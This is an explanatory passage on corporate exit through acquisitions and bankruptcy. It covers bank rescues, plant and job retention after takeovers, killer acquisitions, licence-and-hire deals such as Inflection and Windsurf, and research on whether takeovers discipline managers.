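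Gilson and colleagues found that whole companies with specialized assets were sold less often in bankruptcy, as Shleifer and Vishny's argument would suggest. But bankruptcy sales of whole companies became more common in downturns, even though ordinary takeovers declined. The value of newly announced American deals fell by more than half between the second and fourth quarters of 2007, while sales in bankruptcy peaked during the financial crisis. Gilson and colleagues attribute this to the relative cost of borrowing. When credit is scarce, a strong buyer pays more than usual for a loan, but a company trying to leave bankruptcy pays far more than the buyer, so selling becomes the cheaper way to keep the business going. About 40 percent of the companies sold whole went to financial buyers such as private equity funds, so the buyer need not be a competitor.

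Competition law can also prevent the best buyer from acquiring a firm, though it makes a narrow exception for failing firms. JetBlue agreed in 2022 to buy another American airline, Spirit, but a federal judge blocked the deal in January 2024. Spirit filed for bankruptcy that November, with assets of $9.5 billion. The merger might not have saved Spirit, which, according to Cornerstone Research, blamed a shift in the market since the pandemic that favoured other airlines.

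### Rescues and purchases of sound firms

An acquisition is a rescue if the target, left alone, would be worth less than it owes. Daimler-Benz's purchase of AEG was a rescue by this test, but Compaq's purchase of Digital was not, because Digital had shrunk but was still solvent. Sorting hundreds of deals this way is difficult because it requires estimating what each target would have been worth without a buyer.

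Rescues through the bankruptcy courts are a small share of acquisitions. In Gilson and colleagues' sample, 75 public companies sold substantially all their assets as working businesses over ten years. At the long-run merger rate that Mauboussin and Callahan report, there would have been about 2,300 mergers of listed companies in the same period. The sample does not include every bankruptcy, but even three times as many court sales would be less than a tenth of that number. The court figures also leave out distressed companies that found a buyer before they had to file for bankruptcy, and there may be many of them.

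Profits give a rough idea of how many acquisitions are rescues. In Ito's data on Japanese listed firms, about 30 percent of targets had low productivity, and about a fifth of those, or 6 percent of all targets, were also losing money. Targets in the United States were spread almost evenly from the least profitable firms to the most profitable. If most American acquisitions were rescues, targets would cluster at the bottom. However, low profit is an imperfect sign of distress, since a profitable firm can owe too much and a weak one may have no debts.

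A long decline doesn't reliably indicate insolvency either. Most of the acquired giants in Hannah's study had failed to keep up with the market, but a firm can shrink for forty years and still be solvent when it is acquired.

Cucculelli, in *Exiting the market by M&A*, compared 536 European manufacturers acquired around 2007 to 2009 with 182 that merged between 2010 and 2017. In the earlier group, firms that developed new products and did their own research were more likely to be acquired. In the later group, buyers favoured firms with ready cash and little debt. Neither pattern suggests that buyers were mostly rescuing failing firms. Part of the difference between the groups may come from how Cucculelli identified them, because the earlier firms were still operating when they answered a survey about their takeover, while the later ones no longer existed as legal entities.

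These manufacturers were also small, with a median of 27 employees, and they exited very differently from large firms. Of 14,034 firms active in 2009, about 2,600 were no longer active in 2017, and only 182 of those, or 7 percent, had merged. Many of the others dissolved without a recorded reason, so the count may miss some mergers. Still, a small firm often has little going-concern value apart from its owner's work, and the fixed costs of a deal can use up that value.

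The evidence suggests that most buyers of large listed firms choose solvent targets, many of them past their peak. Dewey was probably right more often about falling firms than about bankrupt ones.

### What happens to large firms in bankruptcy court

Most large companies that file for bankruptcy do not close, at least at first. Of the 350 companies that Gilson and colleagues followed, 237 (68 percent) reorganized, 75 (21 percent) sold substantially all their assets as working businesses, and 38 (11 percent) liquidated.

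Even a reorganization can be a takeover in practice. Some investors buy a bankrupt company's debt cheaply so they can exchange it for a controlling block of shares. The exchange gives them the same control as buying the business at auction, but the case counts as a reorganization.

*Bankruptcy Goes Private* (Roe and Simkovic, 2024) covers bankruptcies of public companies with assets of more than $100 million in 1980 dollars, or around $370 million in 2023 dollars. Nearly 70 percent of those that filed in the 1980s came out of bankruptcy as public companies, compared with fewer than 20 percent in the 2010s. But based on the paper's sample sizes, 223 of the 408 companies that filed in the 2010s, or 55 percent, survived as separate businesses. The rest liquidated or became part of another business.

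The share of cases that end in liquidation depends on the sample. *The Creditor's Guide to Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Outcomes and Recovery Implications* (2021) reports liquidation in 32 percent of 136 cases, three times the share in Gilson and colleagues' study. Going-concern sales made up 22 percent, similar to the share in that study.

Companies often decide whether to reorganize or sell their assets before they file for bankruptcy. Waldock (2019), in *A Typology of U.S. Corporate Bankruptcy*, found that about two-thirds of large Chapter 11 filers set out to reorganize and the rest to sell substantially all their assets. Nearly 60 percent had negotiated with their creditors before filing. Excluding cases with major litigation, only 5 percent of the sample planned to reorganize but ended up liquidating.

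Researchers disagree about whether selling a bankrupt company wastes value. *Bankruptcy Fire Sales*, a study of large public companies, found that sales produced much less value than reorganizations, even after allowing for the lower earnings of the companies sold. Gilson and colleagues found that creditors as a whole recovered no less when a business was sold as a going concern than when it was reorganized. Neither comparison is fully convincing, because companies that choose a sale are often in worse condition and earnings capture only part of that difference. Both comparisons concern price, and a business sold for a low price can still remain intact.

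Large bankruptcy filings have been unusually common in recent years. According to Cornerstone Research, 117 companies with more than $100 million in assets filed in the United States in the year to June 2025, compared with a yearly average of 81 from 2005 to 2024. Thirty-two of them had more than $1 billion in assets. Law360's *Big Corporate Ch. 7s And 11s Up 22% In Turbulent Economy* reported that filings in the following twelve months were 22 percent above the historical average, which would be about 100. Cornerstone Research's *Corporate Bankruptcies Stay Above Historical Norms Despite Declining from Recent Peak* (2026) confirms that the number has started to fall.

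Other counts are much higher because they include smaller companies. S&P Global recorded 372 filings in the first half of 2026, one more than in the same period of 2025, according to CFO Dive (2026). Its threshold is only $2 million in assets or liabilities for companies with public debt and $10 million for private companies, according to S&P Global's *US corporate bankruptcies decline in April to lowest monthly total in 2026* (2026).

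Very few large companies file directly for Chapter 7 liquidation. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in Large Corporate Bankruptcy and Financial Distress* (2021) reports an average of 76 Chapter 11 filings and 3 Chapter 7 filings a year from 2005 to 2020. From January 2020 to June 2025, no company with more than $1 billion in assets filed under Chapter 7. Because some Chapter 11 cases also end in liquidation, these figures understate how often large companies close.

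### Banks

Banks are the clearest case of an arranged takeover, because they can rarely wait for a court. A bank makes long-term loans but must repay many of its depositors on demand. If enough of them withdraw their money at once, the bank can lose its going-concern value within days, so the authorities often look for a buyer over a weekend, while the branches are closed.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits in American banks, usually resolves a failed bank through a "purchase and assumption", in which a healthy bank takes over the deposits and buys some or all of the loans and other assets. The FDIC can instead pay insured depositors directly and sell the assets over time, but it then loses whatever a buyer would have paid for the bank's customers and branches. The law generally requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least.

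First Republic, a California bank with about $229 billion in assets, failed on May 1, 2023, after losing some $100 billion of deposits in a single quarter. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, took over all the remaining deposits and substantially all the assets, but not the corporate bonds or preferred stock. The branches opened that morning as usual. The FDIC agreed to share losses on many of the loans and estimated the cost to its fund at about $13 billion. Federal law normally stops a bank with more than a tenth of the country's deposits from buying another bank, but it exempts purchases of failing banks, so JPMorgan could bid.

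In March 2023, when Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was losing deposits quickly, the Swiss authorities arranged for its larger competitor UBS to buy the whole company for 3 billion francs in shares. An emergency decree removed the need for a shareholder vote. The Swiss regulator also wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds. The holders of these bonds received nothing while the bank's shareholders received something, although bondholders usually rank ahead of shareholders in bankruptcy. In October 2025 a Swiss court held that the write-off had lacked a legal basis, and the regulator said it would appeal.

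JPMorgan and UBS took on very different obligations. JPMorgan left much of what First Republic owed with the FDIC, much as the rival in the worked case leaves debts behind by buying through a court. UBS took on Credit Suisse's lawsuits when it bought the company, and in May 2023 it estimated the possible legal and regulatory costs at $4 billion. The Swiss government had agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS bore the first 5 billion.

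Regulators sometimes can't find a buyer for a failed bank over a weekend. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC moved its business into a temporary bank and ran that bank for about two weeks, until First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, agreed to buy most of it.

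## What passes to the acquirer and what is lost

A buyer that saves a business from being broken up often does not keep all of it. In American manufacturing, acquirers kept only a little more than half of their targets' plants for three years. Employees can also resign, and the routines they share can stop working even when everyone stays.

### Plants

*Post-merger restructuring and the boundaries of the firm* (Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala, 2011) found that buyers of whole companies sold 27 percent of the target's plants within three years and closed 19 percent. They kept the other 54 percent. According to ISBInsight, the sample covers more than 1,300 mergers and acquisitions in American manufacturing between 1980 and 2000.

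About 81 percent of the plants outlasted the company that had owned them, but only 54 percent were still part of the buyer's operations three years later. The first figure is higher because it includes plants that the buyer sold, which keep operating under another owner, at least at first. The higher figure is the better measure of whether a firm's resources survive its exit, while the lower one is better for judging whether acquisitions concentrate resources under one owner. The lower figure would fall further if it accounted for businesses that buyers resell many years later. A buyer may be no poorer after selling plants, since it receives money for them, but it controls less production.

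Of the acquired plants, only those the buyers kept became more productive. Buyers with a good record of running businesses outside their main line also kept more of what they bought. Maksimovic and colleagues conclude that acquirers keep what they can run better than others could and sell the rest. A buyer that only wanted to be bigger would have had little reason to sell a quarter of what it bought. But buyers may also be good at spotting plants that are about to improve, in which case some of the gain would have happened anyway.

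These figures are limited evidence about large firms. Companies that nobody buys also close plants, so acquisition did not cause all of the 19 percent that closed. The shares also count every plant equally, so if buyers mostly closed small plants, far more than 81 percent of the targets' productive capacity stayed in use.

### Jobs and pay

Plants that stay open after an acquisition often employ fewer people, though they can remain productive. Xiaoyang Li's *Productivity, Restructuring, and the Gains from Takeovers* (2013) compares acquired American plants with similar plants that had not changed hands. Acquirers cut investment, wages and employment, but output stayed level with that of the comparison group. Donald Siegel and Kenneth Simons (2010) found a similar pattern in Sweden, using official records that link almost every manufacturing worker to an employer. Their paper, *Assessing the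 Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions on Firm Performance, Plant Productivity, and Workers*, reports that productivity rose after mergers while workplaces and firms shrank.

David Arnold's *Mergers and Acquisitions, Local Labor Market Concentration, and Worker Outcomes* (2019) used American records and found that pay fell mainly after mergers that left workers with noticeably fewer employers to choose from in their area. It found little effect where the two firms did not compete for the same local workers. When a merger does reduce workers' choice of employers, the buyer ends up with more bargaining power over its staff than either firm had before the deal.

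The clearest evidence on large targets concerns buyouts by private equity funds. In *The Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (2019), Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and colleagues compared thousands of American targets from 1980 to 2013 with firms of similar size, age and industry. Relative to those firms, employment over the two years after a buyout fell by 13 percent at companies that had been listed on the stock exchange and rose by 13 percent at companies that had been privately held. Listed companies are usually much larger, so an average over all buyouts would be a poor guide to what happens to a very large firm.

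A competitor may well cut more jobs than a fund would, because it already has its own head office and sales force. In *The Impact of Mergers and Acquisitions on Company Employment in the United Kingdom* (2002), Martin Conyon and colleagues found the largest reductions in employment after hostile takeovers and after mergers between firms in related businesses.

### People who choose to leave

The buyer decides which jobs to cut, but some employees it wants to keep leave anyway, taking with them any know-how that nobody wrote down.

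Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census records to compare workers who joined a company when it bought their high-tech start-up with workers it hired in the ordinary way. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, reports that 33 percent of the acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12 percent of ordinary hires with similar skills and experience.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer and acquired workers do not. An earlier draft, *Predictable Exodus* (2019), compares an acquisition to an experiment that assigns workers to employers almost at random, since employees who did not found the start-up usually have no say in whether it is sold or to whom. The comparison is useful but imperfect. A sale can turn an employee's shares into cash, and some people leave because they can now afford to. Bonuses for staying have the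 opposite effect, so the gap of 21 percentage points reflects several causes.

The gap in departures between acquired workers and new hires also narrows over time. MIT Sloan reports that acquired workers were 15 percent more likely to leave over three years. Even if that means 15 percentage points, it is smaller than the first-year gap. Some of the early leavers would probably have left within three years anyway.

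Some of this know-how ends up in new firms. *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) notes that many leavers start companies, some of which compete with the acquirer. Staff are also harder to keep if the founders go or if the buyer forces the start-up to integrate or relocate. *Who leaves or stays after a start-up is acquired?* (Ballard, 2024) quotes Kim on one example, Hybritech, a San Diego biotechnology company that the drug maker Eli Lilly bought in 1986. He says most of its senior managers left soon afterwards because of a clash of cultures. Hybritech's former chief executive, Howard Greene, went on to found Amylin Pharmaceuticals, and in 2002 Lilly agreed to pay Amylin for a share in a diabetes drug.

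None of this describes a firm the size of Digital. People who join a start-up often want to work in a small company, and an acquisition takes that away. When a large manufacturer changes owners, an accounts clerk there loses less of what attracted her to the job, and probably has less reason to resign.

Executives of established companies often leave after an acquisition. James Walsh (1988), in *Top Management Turnover Following Mergers and Acquisitions*, found that about a quarter of the target's top managers had left after one year and nearly 60 percent after five, well above the normal rate. The most senior managers left soonest. Jeffrey Krug and Walt Shill (2008) reported in *The Big Exit* that acquired companies lost about 21 percent of their executives every year for at least a decade, so many of the replacements left too.

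Some of these managers were the reason the company was for sale, and the acquirer may have bought it in order to replace them. On average, though, their departure seems to harm the company. Albert Cannella and Donald Hambrick (1993) found in *Effects of Executive Departures on the Performance of Acquired Firms* that acquired firms did worse after executives left, and worse still when those executives were senior.

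### What a routine needs in order to survive

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm remembers its routines mainly by performing them. For example, neither a technician nor a designer could write down the whole procedure for repairing a customer's machine that has a strange fault. The technician knows which designer to call, and the designer knows from the technician's questions what has already been ruled out.

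An acquisition can damage a firm's routines. A technician's knowledge of which designer to call becomes worthless when that designer resigns or moves to another site. Routines also hold what Nelson and Winter called a truce. Every organization has conflicts over who decides what and who gets the credit, and people settle into an arrangement they can all tolerate. Merging two sales forces reopens disputes over territories and commissions, and the work suffers until there is a new truce.

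The third reason is that routines are hard to copy without a working original. A firm that opens a second plant can reproduce a routine that nobody fully understands, because staff can go and look at the first plant when something doesn't work. Nelson and Winter called the original a template. If an acquirer closes the target's site and moves the work elsewhere, it has no template to check the copy against. Know-how held in software is easier to copy than the habits of the people who use the software.

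Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen (2004) made the comparison with biology more exact in *The Firm as an Interactor*. Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, such as genes, from interactors, such as animals. Replicators copy themselves, and the interactors' success or failure determines which copies spread. Hodgson and Knudsen classed habits and routines as replicators and firms as interactors. A firm whose routines suit its market grows and spreads them to new sites and staff.

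Acquisition has no close parallel in animals, because an acquirer can keep using the routines of a firm it has absorbed, while a predator cannot use its prey's genes. Whether acquirers do keep using them is a factual question that the theory leaves open. It is hard to study because company accounts and census records do not list routines.

Serguey Braguinsky, Atsushi Ohyama, Tetsuji Okazaki and Chad Syverson (2015) studied Japanese cotton mills around 1900 in *Acquisitions, Productivity, and Profitability*, using unusually detailed records of each mill's machines, output and stock. When they were running, the mills that other firms acquired had produced as much yarn from their machines and labour as the buyers' own mills. They earned much less because they stood idle more often and held too much unsold yarn. After the purchase, stocks fell and the machines ran more of the time.

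The acquired mills improved because their buyers handled uncertain demand better; the mills' spinning had never been the problem. So the routines that spread in these deals were largely the acquirers'. That fits the American plants that became more productive after a takeover. It also complicates the idea that an acquirer gains its targets' know-how, since often it takes over their machines and teaches their staff its own way of working.

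### Integration and autonomy

How much of a target's know-how survives depends partly on how far the buyer integrates the two firms after the deal. In *Managing Acquisitions* (1991), Philippe Haspeslagh and David Jemison described the buyer's options by asking how much the firms must work together for the deal to pay off, and how much independence the target needs to keep what made it worth buying.

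| Type of integration | Need to work together | Need for independence | Likely effect on the target's routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | high | low | The buyer's routines replace most of them |
| Preservation | low | high | They continue, but the buyer learns little from them |
| Symbiosis | high | high | The two firms stay apart at first and share routines gradually |
| Holding | low | low | They continue under new financial controls |

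Absorption suits a purchase like a bank's takeover of a rival's branches, where most of the gain comes from running one system instead of two. But it destroys routines even if the buyer fires nobody. For example, the technician and the designer might both stay, but the designer now belongs to the buyer's engineering department, which accepts questions only through a central help desk. The technician has to submit a form instead of phoning, and the designer no longer hears what the technician has tried. Customers wait longer for repairs, even though both employees still know everything they knew before.

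Preservation avoids this by leaving the two people alone. But the buyer's own technicians, who may have the same trouble with their machines, never meet the designer and so never learn the routine. The buyer can't use it outside the acquired unit, and the whole group loses it if the buyer later closes the unit or the unit's staff leave.

In *What They Know vs. What They Do*, Phanish Puranam and Kannan Srikanth (2007) studied patents from small technology firms that large companies had bought. They found that full integration helped the buyer use knowledge the target already had, but made the target's people less productive at generating further inventions. A buyer can therefore acquire a firm's existing designs and lose much of its ability to produce new ones.

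Symbiosis tries to combine the benefits of absorption and preservation, and Haspeslagh and Jemison regarded it as the hardest approach to manage. It takes years, during which the buyer pays for two organizations, and shareholders who approved the deal for its savings may not wait. A buyer may also use different approaches within one large target, absorbing the payroll department and preserving the laboratory, so calling the whole acquisition "integrated" or "separate" leaves out what happened to particular routines.

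### Products that the buyer stops

An acquirer sometimes buys a product to end it. Questcor, an American drug company, sold Acthar, a very expensive hormone treatment. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a similar drug that might have competed with Acthar. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, alleged that Questcor had bought the rights to keep them from competitors. Questcor and its parent company paid $100 million in 2017 to settle the case.

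Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) tried to measure how common this is in *Killer Acquisitions*. They tracked more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies and checked which showed signs of continued development after a change of owner. Drug projects often fail for scientific reasons, so a stopped project is not evidence on its own. The useful comparison is between projects that overlapped with a drug the buyer already had, meaning they treated the same condition in the same way, and projects that did not.

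By their measure, development continued in 17.5 percent of acquired projects without an overlap and 13.4 percent of those with one. Suppose that a share *k* of the overlapping purchases are killer acquisitions, in which development always stops, and that the others continue at the same rate as projects without an overlap. Then

(1 − *k*) × 17.5 = 13.4, so *k* ≈ 0.234.

About 22.7 percent of all acquisitions involved an overlap. If 23.4 percent of those were killers, then killers made up 5.3 percent of all acquisitions, or 7.4 percent under a different assumption about the other overlapping deals. Development dropped more when the buyer faced few competitors or its patent still had many years to run, because a new rival would then reduce its profits most. Overlapping acquisitions also clustered just below the size at which American law requires companies to notify the authorities of a deal.

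The estimate depends on overlapping projects being as promising as the others. A buyer might also drop one of two similar drugs to avoid paying for the same trials twice, rather than to protect its prices, though the pattern with competition and patents is evidence against this being the main explanation. The targets were mostly small developers without a drug on the market, and the drug industry is unusual in that outsiders can track individual projects. The study does not show that 5 percent of acquisitions of large companies, or of software firms, are killer acquisitions.

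Technology companies usually seem to shut down acquired products for a different reason. In *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought from 2015 to 2017. The buyers shut down most of the acquired products, but only one deal looked like a possible killer acquisition. Gautier and Lamesch concluded that the buyers mainly wanted technology and staff for their existing products. Customers lose the product they were using, but the buyer keeps most of what it paid for. Even a company that kills a drug loses only part of what it owned, because it still holds the patent and can stop others from using it.

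### Licence-and-hire deals

If a buyer wants only the technology and the best staff, it can try to get them without buying the company. Such a deal usually has four steps:

1. The larger firm pays for a licence to the company's technology. The licence is often non-exclusive, so the company still owns the technology and can license it to others.
2. The founders and selected staff resign and take jobs at the larger firm. The company agrees not to sue over the hiring.
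3. The company pays out much of the licence fee to its investors. Employees who hold shares may receive some of it, depending on the terms.
4. The company carries on with its remaining staff, its customers, its brand and whatever cash it kept.

In an ordinary acquisition all shareholders sell on broadly the same terms, but in a licence-and-hire deal the people who move can receive large pay packages while their former colleagues receive little. *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, a commentary by the investment firm Founder Collective, compares employees' shares in such companies to a lottery in which many outcomes pay nothing even when the deal counts as a win. It adds that early investors often still do very well, while later ones get flatter returns.

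Microsoft made a deal of this kind in March 2024 with Inflection AI, a two-year-old company with about 70 employees and a chatbot called Pi. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before. Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and almost all of the team. It reportedly paid about $650 million, roughly $620 million of it for a non-exclusive licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors got back somewhat more than they had put in. The company kept its models and Pi, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI systems to businesses.

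Inflection did not exit by the usual definition, because it was still an independent company with its own board and technology. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) nevertheless ruled in September 2024 that the arrangement was a merger under British law. The law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities. The CMA reasoned that the team, its know-how and the licence to use what it had built were together enough to count as an enterprise. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had few users and little else to set it apart, so its loss would not harm competition much.

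The ruling comes close to Nelson and Winter's view of a firm as a set of shared routines. If most of a working team moves together, it can take those routines with it, and the legal company it leaves behind may matter less than the people. This also makes the Inflection deal different from the departures Kim studied, in which acquired workers mostly leave one at a time and the team breaks up.

OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf, a Californian maker of AI tools for programmers, for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through in July 2025. On July 11 Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Google paid $2.4 billion for the arrangement, which included a non-exclusive licence, and took no shares in Windsurf. On July 14 Cognition, which makes an AI programmer called Devin, agreed to buy the rest of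 the company.

| Part of Windsurf | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 other staff | Google |
| Technology | Cognition owns it; Google may use it |
| Product, brand and customers | Cognition |
| The other staff, more than 200 people | Cognition |

Cognition promised that all remaining Windsurf employees would share in the proceeds of its purchase of the company. Within a month it laid off 30 of them and offered the others money to leave. A count of exits would list Windsurf as one acquisition by Cognition and omit Google, even though Google hired the people who had led the company and designed its product.

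### Suppliers who can walk away

A company also depends on firms it does not own, and a purchase, or even the prospect of one, can make them less willing to work with it. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, the AI company Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI, its main competitor. Anthropic restored the access when Cognition bought Windsurf instead.

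A larger dispute followed SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, another tool in which programmers use AI models from several suppliers. In April 2026 the two companies announced a partnership under which SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. In June SpaceX chose to buy Cursor, and it completed the purchase on August 14, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

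Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on November 12. Contracts normally stay in force when a company changes owners, but this one let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of control. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited a contract that Twitter had broken after Musk bought it, and Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both businesses. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed but said it would provide no new models in the meantime.

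Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, played down the loss of OpenAI's models, saying that they handled about 5 percent of user traffic and that programmers could still reach them with their own OpenAI accounts or through cloud services such as Microsoft's. Anthropic, which had left Windsurf over its prospective owner, stayed with Cursor despite the change of owner and promised it more computing capacity for Claude, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

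The cutoff never happened. On November 12 OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on November 30. On December 2 OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds the newer ones it had refused to provide in August, including Astra, its most advanced model. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their output, and that the financial terms were not disclosed.

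OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, the technology site TechCrunch speculates that OpenAI may want the revenue before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data-centre space to OpenAI. A buyer with less to offer might have lost the supplier for good. SpaceX kept OpenAI as a supplier, but had to negotiate a new contract for what Cursor already had when SpaceX bought it.

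## Which firms get taken over

Evidence from Britain and the United States gives limited support to the view, held by many economists, that takeovers are a check on managers. On this view, if managers run a firm badly, someone will buy it and replace them, so even a large firm can keep its resources only while it uses them well. But profits poorly predict which firms buyers choose, and the very largest firms are hard for anyone to buy.

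### The market for corporate control

The legal scholar Henry Manne made the classic version of the argument in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). He assumed that a company's share price closely follows how well its managers run it. Suppose a company is worth $7 billion under its present managers but would be worth $10 billion under good ones. A bidder can offer the shareholders $8.5 billion, replace the managers, and gain $1.5 billion if the company's value then rises to $10 billion. Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* describes the same steps.

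The threat of a takeover bid may matter more than actual bids. A chief executive who expects poor results to attract a bidder has a reason to improve them, so the threat could put pressure on managers at thousands of firms that nobody ever buys.

The finance economist Michael Jensen applied the idea to whole industries in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (1993). He argued that managers left to themselves are slow to shrink their firms, even when their industry can produce far more than it can sell. A buyer that combines several firms can close the weakest plants. Between 1895 and 1904, American deals combined more than 1,800 firms into 157, and Jensen credits them with removing much of the period's excess capacity. He thought that hostile takeovers, which the target's board opposes, and buyouts financed with debt also removed excess capacity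 in the 1980s.

Hostile takeovers were rare even between 1976 and 1990. Jensen reports about 35,000 American deals in that period. Targets contested 364 of them, and 172 ended in a successful hostile takeover, about one in 200 of all the deals. The threat of a hostile takeover could still have been strong, because managers who expect to lose a fight may agree to sell.

### Singh's test

The Cambridge economist Ajit Singh tested the disciplinary argument on British companies, first in a 1971 book, *Takeovers*, and then in an article, *Take-Overs, Economic Natural Selection, and the Theory of the Firm* (1975). The book used the accounts of several hundred listed companies to study takeovers from 1955 to 1960, and the article added takeovers from 1967 to 1970. Singh compared acquired firms with firms that stayed independent, matching them by size and industry in some tests, and looked for the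 financial measures that best separated the two groups. *Takeovers after Takeovers* (Cosh and Hughes, 2008) reviews both studies.

On average, the acquired firms were smaller, slower-growing and less profitable than the others, as Manne would have expected. But the two groups overlapped so much that the averages were of little use for telling them apart. In 1967–70, sorting firms by profitability alone would have put 46 percent of them in the wrong group, compared with 50 percent for tossing a coin.

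Singh also compared acquired firms with the firms that bought them. The table uses his results to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen acquired firm scored lower than a randomly chosen buyer, assuming that scores in both groups follow a bell curve. If the two groups did not differ on a measure, the chance would be 50 percent.

| Measure | 1955–60 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 86% | 83% |
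| Growth | 69% | 60% |
| Profitability over two years | 61% | 58% |

In the later period, the gaps in growth and profitability are small enough to be chance. A recent fall in profits was a better guide to takeover than the level of profits, at about 69 percent in that period, but size was better still. Singh concluded that an unprofitable firm that wanted to stay independent would be safer growing than becoming more profitable, and that buying other firms might be the fastest way to grow.

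Two further results are hard to reconcile with the idea that takeovers discipline managers. Executives of unsuccessful acquired firms kept their jobs about as often as executives of successful ones. Three years after the takeovers of 1955–60, 77 percent of the combined firms were less profitable, relative to their industries, than the two separate firms had been.

A supporter of Manne could object that profit is the wrong measure of how well a firm is run. A firm that earns 15 percent on its assets is badly run if better managers would earn 25, while a firm that earns 5 percent may be doing as well as anyone could. This is a fair objection, since accounts alone don't show what better managers would earn. But if higher profits barely reduce the risk of a takeover, fear of a takeover gives managers little reason to raise them.

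Later British research mostly supports Singh's findings. Cosh and Hughes reviewed ten studies published since 1991 and found that profits and share returns still did little to predict which firms buyers would choose. In one of the exceptions, a study of 892 companies from 1970 to 1991, higher profits lowered the risk of takeover, though much less after 1982.

The best evidence that takeovers discipline managers comes from hostile bids. A study of 65 hostile and 139 friendly British takeovers between 1985 and 1996 found that the hostile targets' profits had dropped in the year before the bid. Profits rose after the hostile takeovers and did not change significantly after the friendly ones. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a law review survey, concludes that the market for corporate control brings no meaningful benefits. The British results suggest that this goes too far,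 and that Manne's mechanism operates in a small minority of deals.

### Buying other firms to avoid a takeover

Singh's point about growing for safety also appears in economic theory. *Eat or Be Eaten* (Gorton, Kahl and Rosen, 2006) models managers who value their jobs as well as their shares. In the model, a firm can buy only smaller firms, because a larger target is hard to finance and might leave the buyer's managers without control.

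In a hypothetical example, Firms 1, 2 and 3 are worth $10 billion, $7 billion and $5 billion, respectively. There is a 40 percent chance that new technology will make mergers with Firm 1 worthwhile next year.

1. If the technology arrives, Firm 1 will want to buy Firm 2, which would be worth 14 as part of Firm 1. They split the gain of 7, so Firm 1 pays 10.5. Firm 2's shareholders do well, but its manager loses his job.
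2. Firm 2's manager can prevent this by buying Firm 3 now. If the technology then arrives, Firm 2 will be worth 12, too large for Firm 1 to buy.
3. If the technology does not arrive, the purchase turns out to be a mistake and Firm 3 becomes worthless. Firm 1 has no reason to buy anyone.

The purchase is bad for Firm 2's shareholders even if Firm 2 pays no premium. They face a 60 percent chance of losing the $5 billion paid for Firm 3, an average loss of $3 billion. They also give up a 40 percent chance of a $3.5 billion premium, worth $1.4 billion on average. Together, these cost them an average of $4.4 billion. A manager who owns 0.1 percent of the shares bears only $4.4 million of that, and he keeps a job that he had a 40 percent chance of losing. He will buy Firm 3 if keeping the job is worth more than $11 million to him, since 4.4 / 0.4 = 11.

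In general, the manager buys if

*w* > 0.5*αC*₂ + *α*((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)*C*₃

where *w* is the value of keeping the job, *α* is the manager's share of the firm, *ρ* is the chance that mergers become worthwhile, and *C*₂ and *C*₃ are the values of the second and third firms. A manager with a 1 percent stake would need to value the job at more than $110 million. Managers who own more of their firms are therefore less likely to make purchases of this kind.

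A defensive purchase also leaves the remaining firms more exposed. Gorton and colleagues show that with five firms of similar size, managers who care enough about their jobs make two wasteful mergers and prevent the one useful merger. If one firm is far larger than the rest, no purchase can make the others safe. Managers who care mainly about the share price may then buy smaller firms to make their own firm a more appealing target, which *Eat or Be Eaten* (Gorton, Kahl and Rosen, 2009) calls a "positioning" acquisition.

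Buying other firms seems to protect a company from takeover. Cosh and Hughes cite research by Dickerson and colleagues, which found that making an acquisition lowered a British company's later takeover risk by 27 percent in 1948–70 and by 32 percent in 1975–90, mainly because it made the company larger. This doesn't show whether managers bought firms for protection, since purchases made for other reasons would have had the same effect.

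### Size and age in newer data

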